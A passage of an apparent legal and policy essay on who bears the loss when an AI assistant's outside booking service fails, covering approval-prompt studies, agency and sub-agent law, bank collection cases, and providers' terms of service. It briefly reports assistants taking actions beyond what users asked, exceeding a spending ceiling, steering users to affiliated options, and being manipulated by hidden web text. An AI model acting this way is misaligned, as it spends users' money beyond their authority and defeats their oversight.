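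*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the hotel user's situation. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

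The third group did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They let through 148 overreaching actions, about 60% of the total, and had approved 133 of them. The group asked to approve every action blocked about 20 percentage points more overreach, but roughly two in five such actions still succeeded. The participants weren't risking their own money, so real users might be more careful. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a click as proof that someone understood and wanted an action.

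Badly worded prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about assistants and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of these, the prompt hadn't given users enough information, typically because it showed a computer command but not what it would do. A booking prompt has the same fault if it shows only a tool's name instead of "pay $840, no refunds".

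Clear wording isn't always enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The $840 payment looks reasonable to someone who has seen only the price and the hotel, but any reason to refuse it would be in the booking service's history of unpaid refunds.

### Options the user never sees

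Users also can't compare an assistant's choice with the options it rejected, a main reason Genasci Smith and colleagues are skeptical of disclosure. A shopper who sees a "sponsored" label can at least look at the other results. In their example, a travel assistant books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper alternatives with better reviews. Telling the user about the affiliation would be honest, but the user still wouldn't know what alternatives they had missed. Assistants also make some choices without pausing, such as accepting a website's terms and conditions.

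A provider could partly answer this by showing the best offer it rejected. For example, "We chose this room at $840; the same room is $815 elsewhere, but you can't cancel it" would help the user judge the choice. But the provider would still decide which offer to show, and a disloyal one could pick an unattractive alternative to make its own choice look good. An inspector with access to the full record could detect that, but the user probably couldn't.

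Busch is more hopeful about disclosure because assistants can process far more information than people can. Businesses could supply detailed terms in a machine-readable form, and the assistant could pick out what matters to its user. This would work well for a hotel's cancellation policy but badly for commissions paid to the company that runs the assistant, because the assistant would be deciding how much to tell the user about that company's conflict of interest. The screen should show these conflicts in a fixed place that the model can't edit.

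Disclosure is still worth requiring. A false statement about commissions is easier to prove than a biased choice, and regulators, journalists and competitors can read notices that most users skip. But a notice shouldn't relieve the provider of its duty to choose a reliable service or to put the user's interests first.

### Three notices for the hotel booking

The evidence on prompts favours a few short notices that describe consequences. Suppose the service's name is Example Bookings, it acts for the user, and the provider has agreed to refund failed bookings. Before paying, the assistant could display:

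> Example Bookings, a separate company acting for you, will receive your name, email address and $840 to book your hotel. It will pay us $84. You can't cancel, but we will refund you if the hotel has no booking for you.

If the provider hasn't accepted that responsibility, the notice must identify who has, or state that nobody has. When the hotel still has no reservation after a reasonable wait, the user needs a second notice:

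> Example Bookings has taken your $840, but the hotel has no booking for you. Shall we book a similar room for $850 while we try to get your money back?

The assistant has to ask because a second payment would bring the user's spending to $1,690, well over the original ceiling. Once the task is over, the last notice should help with a claim:

> Example Bookings took $840 on 3 March, and the hotel told us on 5 March that it had no booking. You can download the full record, with every message and payment, to support your refund claim.

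The first notice probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since an ordinary user would have had no reason to distrust Example Bookings. It would have changed the outcome only if the provider had known about earlier failures and added the warning that article 15 requires. The second notice would have saved the user the most trouble, because a replacement at $850 would have cost $10 more than the original room, while the one they eventually found cost $310 more. The third notice doesn't save money by itself, but it gives the user the evidence they need to recover the $840.

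## Who bears the loss when the outside service fails

The user can now prove that Example Bookings took $840 and booked nothing, but proof only helps against a company that has to pay. Example Bookings caused the loss, but it may have no money, or the user may have no contract with it to sue on. The assistant's provider agreed to act for the user, but legal systems differ on whether that makes it liable for another company's failure.

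There are two possible starting rules for deciding who bears the loss. Under full responsibility, the assistant's provider is responsible for the booking service's conduct as if it were the provider's own. Under choice-only responsibility, the provider is responsible only for how it chose and instructed the service.

The two rules give different results only when the provider did its part properly. A provider that chose a service with a long history of failing to pay refunds would be liable under either rule. The comparison therefore uses a case in which the user allowed the delegation, the provider chose carefully and gave correct instructions, and the booking service was at fault.

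### Answering for a sub-agent

Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement makes an agent fully responsible for its sub-agent's conduct, even if the agent chose the sub-agent well. If the booking service was the provider's sub-agent, the provider owes the user $1,150 even if it checked the service faultlessly.

The provider isn't responsible for everything that goes wrong with the holiday. If the service reserves the room correctly and the hotel then gives it to someone else, the hotel is at fault, and it is a counterparty, not a sub-agent. Also, only the principal can hold the provider responsible for the service's mistakes. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent who lawfully appoints a sub-agent isn't responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts, so a hotel that lost money through the service's mistake couldn't claim from the provider on the basis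 of that appointment.

English law also starts from full responsibility but lets the contract remove it, as it did in *Calico Printers' Association, Ltd. v. Barclays Bank, Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1931). A textile company had sent goods to Beirut. Barclays was to collect the price through a foreign bank the company had nominated, and the buyers would get the documents for the goods once they paid. The company also asked Barclays to do its best to store the goods and insure them against fire. Barclays passed the instruction on, but the foreign bank didn't insure the goods, and they burned before anyone had paid for them.

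The trial judge found the foreign bank negligent because it neither arranged the insurance nor told Barclays that there was none. But the company's claim against that bank failed because the two had no contract. Its claim against Barclays also failed, because Barclays' conditions stated that collections were at the depositor's risk and that "no liability whatever" attached to the bank for them or for storage and insurance.

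A user whose AI assistant books a hotel through an outside service could have no one to sue if the booking fails. This would happen if the assistant provider's terms disclaim responsibility for outside services and the law gives the user no claim against the booking service. If only one of these were true, the user could still sue the other company.

### Answering only for the choice

Under article 399(2) of *The Code of Obligations* (1911), as translated by droit-bilingue.ch, a Swiss provider whose client has authorised the delegation is responsible only for taking care in choosing and instructing the outside service. On the facts assumed here, the provider would owe the user nothing. It would also owe nothing for failing to notice that the hotel had no reservation, unless a court treated that check as part of instructing the service or decided that the provider had never handed the task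 over.

French law protects the representative further with article 1994's test of whether the substitute was "notoriously incapable or insolvent", as translated in *Article 1989 of the French Civil Code*. Under the insolvency part of the test, the provider bears the loss on a prepaid booking if the travel trade already knew that the service couldn't pay its debts, and the user bears it if the collapse surprised everyone. When the user names the service, the article doesn't make the provider liable for the choice.

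Under both codes, a representative who delegates without permission loses this protection. Article 399(1) makes a Swiss representative in that position liable for the third party's actions "as if they were his own". A provider that wants to be responsible only for its choice of service therefore has a strong reason to get the user's permission and record it.

### When the same service can be a helper or a substitute

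German law contains both rules, so the outcome can depend on how a court classifies the booking service. According to LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, section 664 of the Civil Code makes a representative who was allowed to transfer the task liable only for fault in the transfer. For a helper's fault, the same section applies section 278, which makes the representative fully responsible. Lecture notes from Saarland University's *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht* explain that section 278 attributes the helper's misconduct to the debtor with no possibility of excuse. In German tort law, by contrast, a business is liable for its helpers only if it was itself at fault, although the law presumes that it was.

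Koller (1985), in *Das Haftungsprivileg des Geschäftsbesorgers gem. §§664 Abs. 1 Satz2, 675 BGB*, an article on this exemption, points out that section 278 covers independent companies as well as a provider's own staff. If the assistant stays in charge and uses Example Bookings to enter the reservation, the provider owes $1,150. If the assistant hands over the whole request with permission and takes no further part, section 664 would leave the user to pursue Example Bookings.

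This lets a provider reduce its liability by doing less, because the more of the task it hands to the outside service, the more that service looks like a substitute. A user who pays for a capable assistant would hardly expect the company selling it to face less liability when it helps less.

Section 675 leaves section 664 out of the rules for paid work, so it is also unclear whether a paid provider can use section 664. Koller describes how Germany's former supreme court, the Reichsgericht, first extended the protection to paid representatives, later refused to, and then extended it again. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice followed the Reichsgericht in extending the protection, without giving its own reasons.

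In Koller's example, someone who promises to paint a room for free, falls ill and sends a substitute with the owner's permission should be responsible only for the choice of substitute. A professional painter who charges for the job should not get the same protection. Koller still defends that protection for paid representatives who manage someone else's affairs, because they must decide what would be best for the client. Full responsibility for a helper's failures could distort those decisions by giving the representative a financial interest in avoiding helpers or hiring expensive ones.

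On the same reasoning, Koller would deny the protection to a representative who hires the helper at the representative's own expense, since that representative already has a reason to pick the cheapest company and would have even more reason if the client bore the risk. The protection also wouldn't apply where the representative had no real discretion. An assistant choosing among hotels and booking services has discretion, and the user's money pays for the booking, so Koller's test could well favour the provider.

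The argument for holding the provider liable only for its choice of service would be weaker if the service paid it an $84 commission. Koller criticised German banks' standard terms because they let a bank consider its own interests when bringing in another company, yet still made it liable only for its choice of that company. In Koller's view, the limit exists to keep a representative's own interests out of the decision, so a bank that considers its own interests loses the justification for the limit. The same reasoning fairly applies to a provider that earns more from one booking service than another.

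### Two rules for collecting money

For about a century, American courts heard cases about a close commercial equivalent of the hotel booking. A customer gave a local bank a cheque or another order to pay, and the bank had to collect the money in a distant town where it had no office. It sent the order to a second bank there, called a correspondent. If the correspondent lost the money, either the first bank or the customer had to bear the loss.

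Courts following the New York rule put the loss on the first bank, while those following the Massachusetts rule held it responsible only for choosing a suitable correspondent and sending it the paper properly. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Exchange National Bank of Pittsburgh v. Third National Bank of New York*, decided in 1884.

In the summer of 1875, a Pittsburgh bank bought eleven drafts, which are written orders to pay, from an iron seller. The seller had addressed them to "Walter M. Conger, Sec'y Newark Tea Tray Co." and said the tea tray company owed the money. The Pittsburgh bank sent the drafts for collection to a New York bank, which forwarded them to a correspondent in Newark.

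A draft binds the person it is addressed to only after that person accepts it, usually by signing. Conger told the Newark bank that he wouldn't accept drafts of this kind as the company's secretary. The Newark bank let him accept in his own name instead and told nobody in Pittsburgh. By the time the Pittsburgh bank learned of this in October, the iron seller and the man who had endorsed the drafts were both insolvent, and none of the drafts was paid.

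The New York bank argued that it had chosen a competent correspondent and had done all it promised. By the Supreme Court's count, courts in eight states would have agreed. They reasoned that everyone knew a bank couldn't collect in another town with its own staff, so the customer had authorised a correspondent and accepted the risk. They also reasoned that the bank's benefit from the work was too small to support a promise to cover the correspondent's mistakes.

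The Supreme Court preferred the New York rule. The bank had agreed "to do the thing, and not merely to procure it to be done", and a company that makes such an agreement is responsible for whoever it uses to carry it out. The Court reasoned that needing a helper made no difference, because otherwise no main contractor would ever be liable in a business that obviously required subcontractors. The Court sent the case back for a new trial because the lower court had made no finding on the amount of the loss.

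Who bears the loss depends on what the assistant promised, even if it had no access to the hotel's reservation system. The New York bank had no office in Newark either. An assistant that says "I'll book your hotel" promises to make the booking, while one that says "I'll pass your request to a booking company" promises only to arrange for another company to make it. The Supreme Court accepted that a bank could agree only to forward a draft, and would then owe no more than good faith and a sensible choice of correspondent. Some providers would find it hard to argue that they made only this kind of limited promise, given how their assistants are advertised.

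The New York rule also made the first bank liable if its correspondent became insolvent. The Court relied on an earlier House of Lords decision, *Mackersy v Ramsays*, in which bankers in Edinburgh had agreed to obtain payment of a bill in Calcutta. They worked through a London firm, which used a Calcutta firm that received the money and then failed. The Edinburgh bankers had to pay their client, who had no contract with either of the other firms. *City of Douglas v. Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas* (vLex) describes the rule as making the first bank in effect "a guarantor of the solvency and diligence" of its correspondents.

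A bank could be liable for the whole loss even when it had been careful and earned almost nothing. In *Streissguth v. National German-American Bank* (vLex), a bank used ordinary care in choosing its correspondent, which collected a draft and never handed over the money. The only fee was 52 cents, which the correspondent also kept. The bank still had to pay the customer the amount of the draft, with interest from November 1888.

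### How the banks escaped the New York rule

Statutes eventually reversed the result for banks. Section 4-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that US states have adopted, provides that a collecting bank isn't liable for the "insolvency, neglect, misconduct, mistake, or default of another bank or person". The official comment in the D.C. Council's *Responsibility for collection or return; when action timely* describes this as adopting the Massachusetts rule. Even New York has enacted the section, as Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-202* shows.

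Under the Code, a bank must still use ordinary care in selecting intermediaries and giving them proper instructions, and the official comment adds that the bank can't disclaim this duty. A provider that relies on the banking example should accept this rule too, which would mean that its terms of service could not excuse a careless choice of booking service.

The Massachusetts rule is easier to accept for collecting a cheque than for booking a hotel. Cheques pass through banks, which regulators supervise and which all perform the same routine task. An assistant may find a service in an open registry that hardly screens its entries, and may let that service make a decision as well as handle money. These differences weaken the argument providers might still make from history, that legislators tried full responsibility and dropped it.

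The banking rule also put customers at risk. A 1930 Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw concerned a bank that had accepted cheques for collection on terms that made it responsible only for its own negligence. The Court observed that depositors risked finding that their only debtor was a distant bank. If an assistant is responsible only for its choice of service, a user booking a hotel takes the same risk with a booking service they have never heard of.

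### Suing the service directly

Choice-only responsibility is much easier to justify if the user can sue the company that failed. French law gives that right "in all cases", whether or not the representative is also liable. Article 399(3) of Swiss law instead lets the client enforce the representative's claims against the third party. The French right is worded as the client's own, while the Swiss wording gives the user the provider's claim, including any weaknesses in the provider's contract with Example Bookings.

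The American bank cases show why the direct claim matters in a long chain. In *Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond v Malloy* (1924), two brothers deposited a $9,000 cheque with a small bank in Perry, Florida. It passed through banks in Jacksonville and Atlanta to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which sent it to the North Carolina bank that was supposed to pay it. That bank paid with a draft on another bank, where it didn't have enough money, so the draft failed. Each bank then charged the loss back to the one before it, until the loss reached the brothers.

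The U.S. Supreme Court said the state decisions conflicted "beyond the possibility of reconciliation". Under the New York rule, customers could claim only from the first bank. Under the Massachusetts rule, each correspondent became the customer's agent and owed them duties directly. A Florida statute displaced the New York rule that federal courts normally followed, so the brothers could sue the Richmond bank, the fourth in the chain. The bank lost because it had accepted a draft instead of money without their authority. It couldn't rely on a banking custom to justify this, because the brothers didn't know about the custom and it was too uncertain to bind them anyway.

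Each of the old American rules therefore gave the customer only one company to sue. Section 3.15 of the Restatement is better for the customer, because it treats the sub-agent as the principal's agent too. In a state that follows it, a user who booked a hotel could claim from the provider and, if Example Bookings broke its own duty as an agent, also from Example Bookings. Being able to claim from both is especially useful when one of them may be a start-up with little money.

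English law long made it difficult for a principal to claim directly against a sub-agent. The principal needed a contract with the sub-agent, and permitting the agent to use a sub-agent wasn't enough. In *Calico Printers Association v Barclays Bank Limited*, Mr Justice Wright held that the principal must also have authorised the agent to create that contract, "a very different matter requiring precise proof". De Bussche could meet that test because he had approved Alt and dealt with his firm. Calico Printers couldn't, even though it had nominated the foreign bank itself. A user who never saw the hotel booking service's name would have an even weaker case.

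At the time, the law of negligence rarely compensated people for purely financial losses. That began to change in 1963, when the House of Lords accepted in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* that someone who takes on responsibility for giving information can owe a duty of care even without a contract.

*Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994) extended this reasoning to sub-agents. The claimants were "names" at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who backed insurance policies with their personal wealth. Some had hired an agent that then appointed a second firm, the managing agent, to write the insurance. After heavy losses, these names alleged that the managing agents had been careless. The House of Lords held that the managing agents owed the names a duty of care, despite having no contract with them, because they had assumed responsibility for the names' affairs. The firms that had appointed the managing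 agents also remained answerable to the names.

The decision doesn't give every client a claim against every subcontractor. Lord Goff, who gave the leading speech, thought the situation unusual and contrasted it with building work, where an owner with a complaint about a subcontractor normally has to pursue the main contractor. Example Bookings could argue that it was like a subcontractor because it dealt only with the provider. The user could reply that the service knew the guest's name, took the guest's money and agreed to find the guest a room. The user's argument seems stronger when the service chooses the hotel, and weaker when it only enters a reservation the assistant has already settled.

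### Allocating the $1,150

The table assumes that a court would count the user's whole loss as damages and ignores the cost of suing.

| Legal position | If the booking service can pay | If the booking service is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility | The provider pays the user $1,150 and recovers it from the service | The provider loses $1,150 |
| Choice-only responsibility, with a direct claim | The service pays the user $1,150 | The user loses $1,150 |
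| No claim against either company, as in *Calico Printers* | The user loses $1,150 | The user loses $1,150 |
| Careless choice or instructions that caused the loss | The provider pays the user $1,150 and may recover it from the service | The provider loses $1,150 |

When the service can pay, both full responsibility and choice-only responsibility should eventually put the loss on the company that caused it. The rules differ in who has to pursue that company. When the service is insolvent, who bears the unrecovered loss depends on the rule. Creditors sometimes recover part of what they are owed. If they receive ten cents on the dollar, whoever holds the claim gets $115 and loses $1,035.

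Pursuing a claim against the service is harder for the user than it appears from the table. Few people would spend $1,500 on a lawyer to recover $1,150 from a company in another country. A provider that has sent the same service thousands of customers can combine its claims, deduct them from future payments or threaten to send customers elsewhere. A user with only a direct claim may therefore recover nothing, even if the service is solvent.

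How the service is classified can move a case from one row to another. If Example Bookings is a counterparty, section 3.15 doesn't make the provider responsible for it. The user then has a buyer's claim against Example Bookings, and the result resembles choice-only responsibility. Two users could therefore lose the same amount in the same way but have different rights, without having been told which kind of company took their money.

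### Who can prevent the loss

Economists usually start by asking who can avoid a loss most cheaply. In *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation*, Rasmusen (1995) applies this idea to agents who make mistaken contracts. He considers whether the principal or the outsider should bear the cost, assuming that the agent bears none, but the same algebra also works for a provider and a user.

Let *x* be what the provider spends on care and *y* what the user spends, counting time and trouble as well as money. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of failure, which falls as either spends more, and let *L* be the loss. The total cost is

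*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

The total of spending on care and expected losses is lowest when each party spends up to the point where another dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by one dollar. If the provider has to pay for the loss, it has a reason to spend the right amount, but the user has no financial reason to take care. If the user has to pay, the provider has none, apart from its reputation. Dividing the loss doesn't solve the problem, because each side then considers only its own share.

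The better rule depends on whose lack of care would do more damage. A user booking a hotel can do little to prevent the failure, since they don't choose the booking service, can't see its record and may not know it exists. The provider can investigate the service and check with the hotel before paying. Under choice-only responsibility, a provider that didn't investigate would have to pay only if a user could prove that this was careless. Full responsibility gives the provider a reason to investigate without a lawsuit about its internal procedures.

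The user has some control over the size of the loss. Suppose the assistant promptly reports the missing reservation and offers a similar room for $850, but the user waits and pays $1,150. Courts generally don't compensate people for losses they could reasonably have avoided, so the user would recover $850: the lost $840 plus the extra $10 for the similar room. The user would bear the other $300. Rasmusen considers a similar rule for outsiders, in which the principal bears the cost of a mistaken contract unless the outsider was careless.

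A moral argument also supports full responsibility for the provider. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), compares agency to a technology that lets people do more than they could alone, and argues that those who choose to use it and benefit from it should also bear its foreseeable costs. Dalley is mainly concerned with what principals owe to outsiders, and there the theory assigns the costs to the user, who chose to act through the provider. But between the user and the provider, the provider chose to use Example Bookings. That choice let it sell a booking service without building one, and perhaps earned it $84 as well. With a failure rate of one in 200, occasional losses are a foreseeable cost of that choice.

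### Who can spread it

An unexpected $1,150 bill can ruin one person's holiday budget, while a large provider can treat it as an ordinary expense. A provider with 10,000 bookings a year and one failure in 200 should expect about 50 failures, costing $57,500. If the failures are independent, most years would have between about 36 and 64 of them, costing $41,400 to $73,600. The provider can plan for that and add $5.75 to the price of each booking. Users could buy their own insurance, but they would have to know about the risk first, and an insurer would charge each of them for paperwork.

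Losses from insolvency are harder to spread because they affect many bookings at once. If a booking service collapses while it holds money for 400 unfulfilled bookings, and each user loses $1,150, the provider owes $460,000 in a single day, as much as it would owe for eight years of ordinary failures. A large technology company could absorb that, but a start-up might fail too, and its users would then have claims against two insolvent companies.

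Full responsibility therefore protects users only as far as the provider can pay. A provider can limit the risk by capping how much money any one service holds for its users, by paying services only after the hotel confirms, or by insuring against a large collapse. Choice-only responsibility would divide the $460,000 loss among 400 people, most of whom had no way to limit it beforehand.

### The cost of full responsibility

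The strongest practical argument against full responsibility is that assistants would use fewer services. Koller's reasoning suggests that a provider would favour companies certain to be solvent, because the user would pay their higher prices while the provider avoided the risk.

Suppose Example Bookings offers a room for $840 and fails once in 200 bookings, while a large competitor offers the same room for $870 and almost never fails. Using Example Bookings costs the provider an average of $5.75 in compensation. Using the competitor costs the provider nothing, but the user pays $30 more. Example Bookings would leave the provider and user together $24.25 better off on average, yet a provider that considers only its own liability would choose the competitor. That choice would also be disloyal, because the provider would be spending the user's money to protect itself.

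The provider can largely solve this problem by charging for the risk. If it adds a disclosed $5.75 fee to bookings through Example Bookings, the user compares $845.75 with $870 and would normally choose the lower total. The fee covers the provider's expected cost, and the user gets the saving along with a promise of repayment. A provider that charges the same fee for every service, or includes it in a subscription, would still be tempted to choose the more expensive service.

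Charging for the risk works only if someone can estimate it. For a new service with no record, the provider can't tell whether the failure rate is one in 200 or one in 20, and at one in 20 the expected loss is $57.50. A $30 saving is worth the risk only if the service fails less than about once in 38 bookings. A provider facing full responsibility may reasonably leave such services out, and some of them will be honest newcomers. That would hurt users in the long run, because established companies have less reason to cut their prices when newcomers can't reach customers.

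Choice-only responsibility keeps the newcomer available, but it moves a risk that the provider can't estimate to a user who is even less able to estimate it. It may also reward newcomers that take less care. Koller draws on an economic analysis of financially weak contractors, in which a company that must cut its price to make up for its risk of insolvency may also spend less on care, since it couldn't pay for a serious failure anyway. The cheapest option in a list of booking services may come from such a company.

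A provider that takes full responsibility can still let its assistant use services it won't vouch for, as long as the user chooses them. French law similarly holds a representative liable for a careless choice only when the client named nobody. An assistant could tell the user that an unfamiliar company offers the room for $30 less, that the provider won't refund a failed booking there, and that an $870 room with a refund is also available. A user who then picks the unfamiliar company has knowingly accepted the risk, but the provider should bear the loss if the assistant picks it without telling the user.

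## How contract terms, payment rules and statutes move the loss

A contract can replace the default rule on who is responsible for a failed outside service, as Barclays' conditions did in *Calico Printers*. An AI assistant's terms of service, which users accept when they open an account, put most of the risk of outside services on the user. Consumer law and payment rules can reduce some of that risk. They protect the user fairly well against losing the $840 paid to Example Bookings, but poorly against the extra $310 that the replacement room cost.

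### What users agree to

ChatGPT reaches many outside services through connected apps. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated 13 November), people use those apps at their own risk and should enable one only if they know and trust the application behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy. OpenAI may review apps but accepts no obligation to do so. The clause makes the user responsible for choosing the service carefully, a duty that agency law places on the agent, although OpenAI is much better placed to find out how an app treats its customers.

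Another clause covers "dots", OpenAI's autonomous agents. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, dates it to 30 September 2026. The clause makes users responsible for transactions a dot carries out for them, and for monitoring their accounts and promptly raising any errors with the bank or payment provider. A user whose dot had paid Example Bookings would therefore have to take any error to the bank or payment provider first.

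Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning what Claude does on the user's behalf. Users again use outside services at their own risk, and they should not rely on any action without independently confirming it, which in the hotel example would mean contacting the hotel themselves. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses arising from their use of Actions, so if a hotel sued Anthropic over a booking, the company could try to recover its losses from the user. Under OpenAI's US consumer terms, only businesses have to give such an indemnity.

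These two companies are not unusual. *Express disclaimer*, part of a survey of terms by the research project Loyal Agents, covers the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of 19 April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, and paying for a subscription made little difference. None of the four expressly denied being the user's agent, although OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, do deny it in their business terms.

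That silence leaves a consumer free to argue that the provider is an agent, and OpenAI's publicity would help. When it launched purchases inside ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT "simply acts as the user's AI agent" and compared it to a digital personal shopper, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. A marketing phrase doesn't create a legal relationship by itself, but a court would look at what the company offered to do, and a human personal shopper is usually the customer's agent.

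A user who wins that argument may still recover little, because the terms also cap what the provider pays. The table compares the caps in Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for US consumers, and the Google and xAI terms that *Loyal Agents* surveyed. The subscriber in the last column has paid $20 a month for exactly one year.

| Provider | Terms effective | Cap on total liability | Free user | Subscriber |
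|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| OpenAI (US) | 1 January 2026 | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Google | 22 May 2024 | Twelve months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |
| xAI | 10 April 2026 | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |

Every cap is far below $1,150. Anthropic's terms also exclude all damages, direct or indirect, as far as the law allows, so its cap matters only where the law doesn't allow that exclusion. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, which gives it an argument against paying the $310. The user could reply that paying more for a replacement is the most direct result of not getting the room.

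OpenAI's US terms also require individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. They allow claims in small claims court, which is the right place for a $1,150 dispute. The terms' ban on class actions matters more when a booking service collapses. If 400 customers with the same lawyers brought claims over it, an arbitration company would handle them in batches of up to 50, so at least eight arbitrators would decide essentially the same question.

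Outside services also protect themselves with disclaimers. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Instacart, the grocery delivery company, tells customers that they connect another company's automated system at their own risk and that such tools may "act inconsistently with your intent". If an order goes wrong somewhere between the assistant and the shop, the assistant's provider and the outside service may both have disclaimed responsibility, leaving the user with no promise from anyone.

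### Unfair terms in the EU and the UK

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but consumers seldom find unconscionability easy to prove. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 sets a lower threshold. A term that the consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business performs badly or not at all. A $100 cap on liability for an $840 loss could reasonably be described as such a term.

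The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that a national court must disregard an unfair term and may not rewrite it to make it fair. If a provider's $100 cap is found unfair, the judge can't substitute $500, and the provider owes whatever the user can recover under the ordinary law of damages. Providers therefore have a good reason to avoid very harsh caps.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses much the same fairness test and adds firmer rules for services. A business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill. It can't exclude liability for failing to do so, or cap that liability below the price of the service. A $120 cap on a $240 subscription could fail for that reason alone, and a $240 cap would still have to pass the fairness test.

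OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. According to ConductAtlas, the liability cap of $100 or a year's fees is in an addendum for business users. A consumer in Lyon may therefore have a better contract for the same assistant than one in Chicago. Birhane (2026) still found problems with responsibility, liability and rights when analysing the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer, as well as the better-known problem of customers' data being used for training.

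Providers' one promising defence is that the 1993 directive does not let a court judge the fairness of a plainly worded term that defines the main subject of the contract. A provider could argue that "we connect you to other companies" describes what it sells and isn't a disclaimer. That would be convincing if the product only connected people, but much less so if the screen displayed "I'll book it for you" and the limit appeared only on page nine of the terms.

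Striking out every disclaimer in the terms only restores the default rule. If that rule is choice-only responsibility, a provider that chose Example Bookings carefully would still owe nothing for the booking service's failure.

### What the non-waiver clause would change

Section 3(g)(3) of the June U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act would give Americans some of this protection for assistants that the bill covers. It would bar contracts from waiving, limiting or modifying the bill's duties, or from lowering what the user may reasonably expect.

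Several of the terms above would then lose much of their effect. A provider couldn't defend against a claim of carelessness by pointing out that the user had agreed to check every app. It also couldn't rely on an instruction to confirm all actions independently, because a user whose assistant reports that a hotel room is booked can reasonably expect to have the room.

But the clause protects duties and the caps limit remedies, so a provider could accept that its assistant must act prudently and still argue that the parties may agree on what a breach costs. The user could answer that a duty is "limited" if the damages for breaching it can't exceed $100. The draft leaves this open. However, the FTC would enforce the duties, and a contract between a provider and its customer can't cap a fine. In a private claim under state law, the cap would probably survive unless a court decided that the federal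 duty also governed that claim.

S. 5051 doesn't allocate the loss either. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that existing rules on unauthorised transactions, rescission and consumer payments only partly fit autonomous conduct. The firm gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that results in a much more expensive booking than the user expected. Senator Josh Hawley's planned bill on hacking would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to Roll Call, the law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that the FTC's existing powers and state tort law could already hold companies to account. Neither the bill nor the existing law Ohm described would help a user much when a reasonably careful provider picks a service that fails.

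### When the assistant's bargain binds its user

The hotel or booking service may also have a claim against the user if the assistant agreed to something the user never wanted. For example, if the assistant ignores the $900 ceiling and accepts a room at $1,400, the user may have to pay the hotel first and argue with the provider afterwards.

In the United States, the analysis starts with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 14 allows "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review, to form a contract even if no individual knew what they had done. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording assistants' consent to terms, treats this as binding the person behind the assistant even if that person was unaware of the contract. It also points out that connection protocols establish whether an assistant may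 call a service, but not the conditions attached to the call. An assistant could therefore accept a no-refund clause from Example Bookings that nobody on the user's side had read.

However, section 14 removes only the objection that no human reviewed the transaction. Under section 9 of the same act, the transaction must still be attributable to the user, and the ordinary law of authority and mistake helps decide whether it is.

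Section 10 of UETA covers errors, but it mostly helps people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's program. A traveller who types 11 rooms instead of one on a hotel's website can sometimes cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the order. A traveller whose own assistant ordered 11 rooms doesn't get the same right. Section 10 does help if the two sides agreed on a security procedure and one of them didn't follow it, when following it would have caught the error. South and colleagues see their delegation credentials as the digital equivalent of such a procedure. If a hotel had agreed to check the credential but missed its $900 limit and took a $1,400 booking, the user would have a good case for cancelling.

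In July 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation. Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a hotel booking, these factors conflict because the provider controls most of the settings but the user gets the room. However, the guide distinguishes the person who uses a system from a company that offers it as a service, so Article 7 would probably attribute the booking to the user.

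Article 8, which countries may leave out, is the escape route. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

The second condition does most to protect sellers. If the assistant books three nights at the hotel's usual price of $1,400, the hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the user is bound. If a misplaced digit made the assistant agree to $14,000 for an ordinary room, the hotel should have noticed the mistake. The guide also applies the article to interference by third parties, so it could cover an assistant manipulated by hidden text on a web page.

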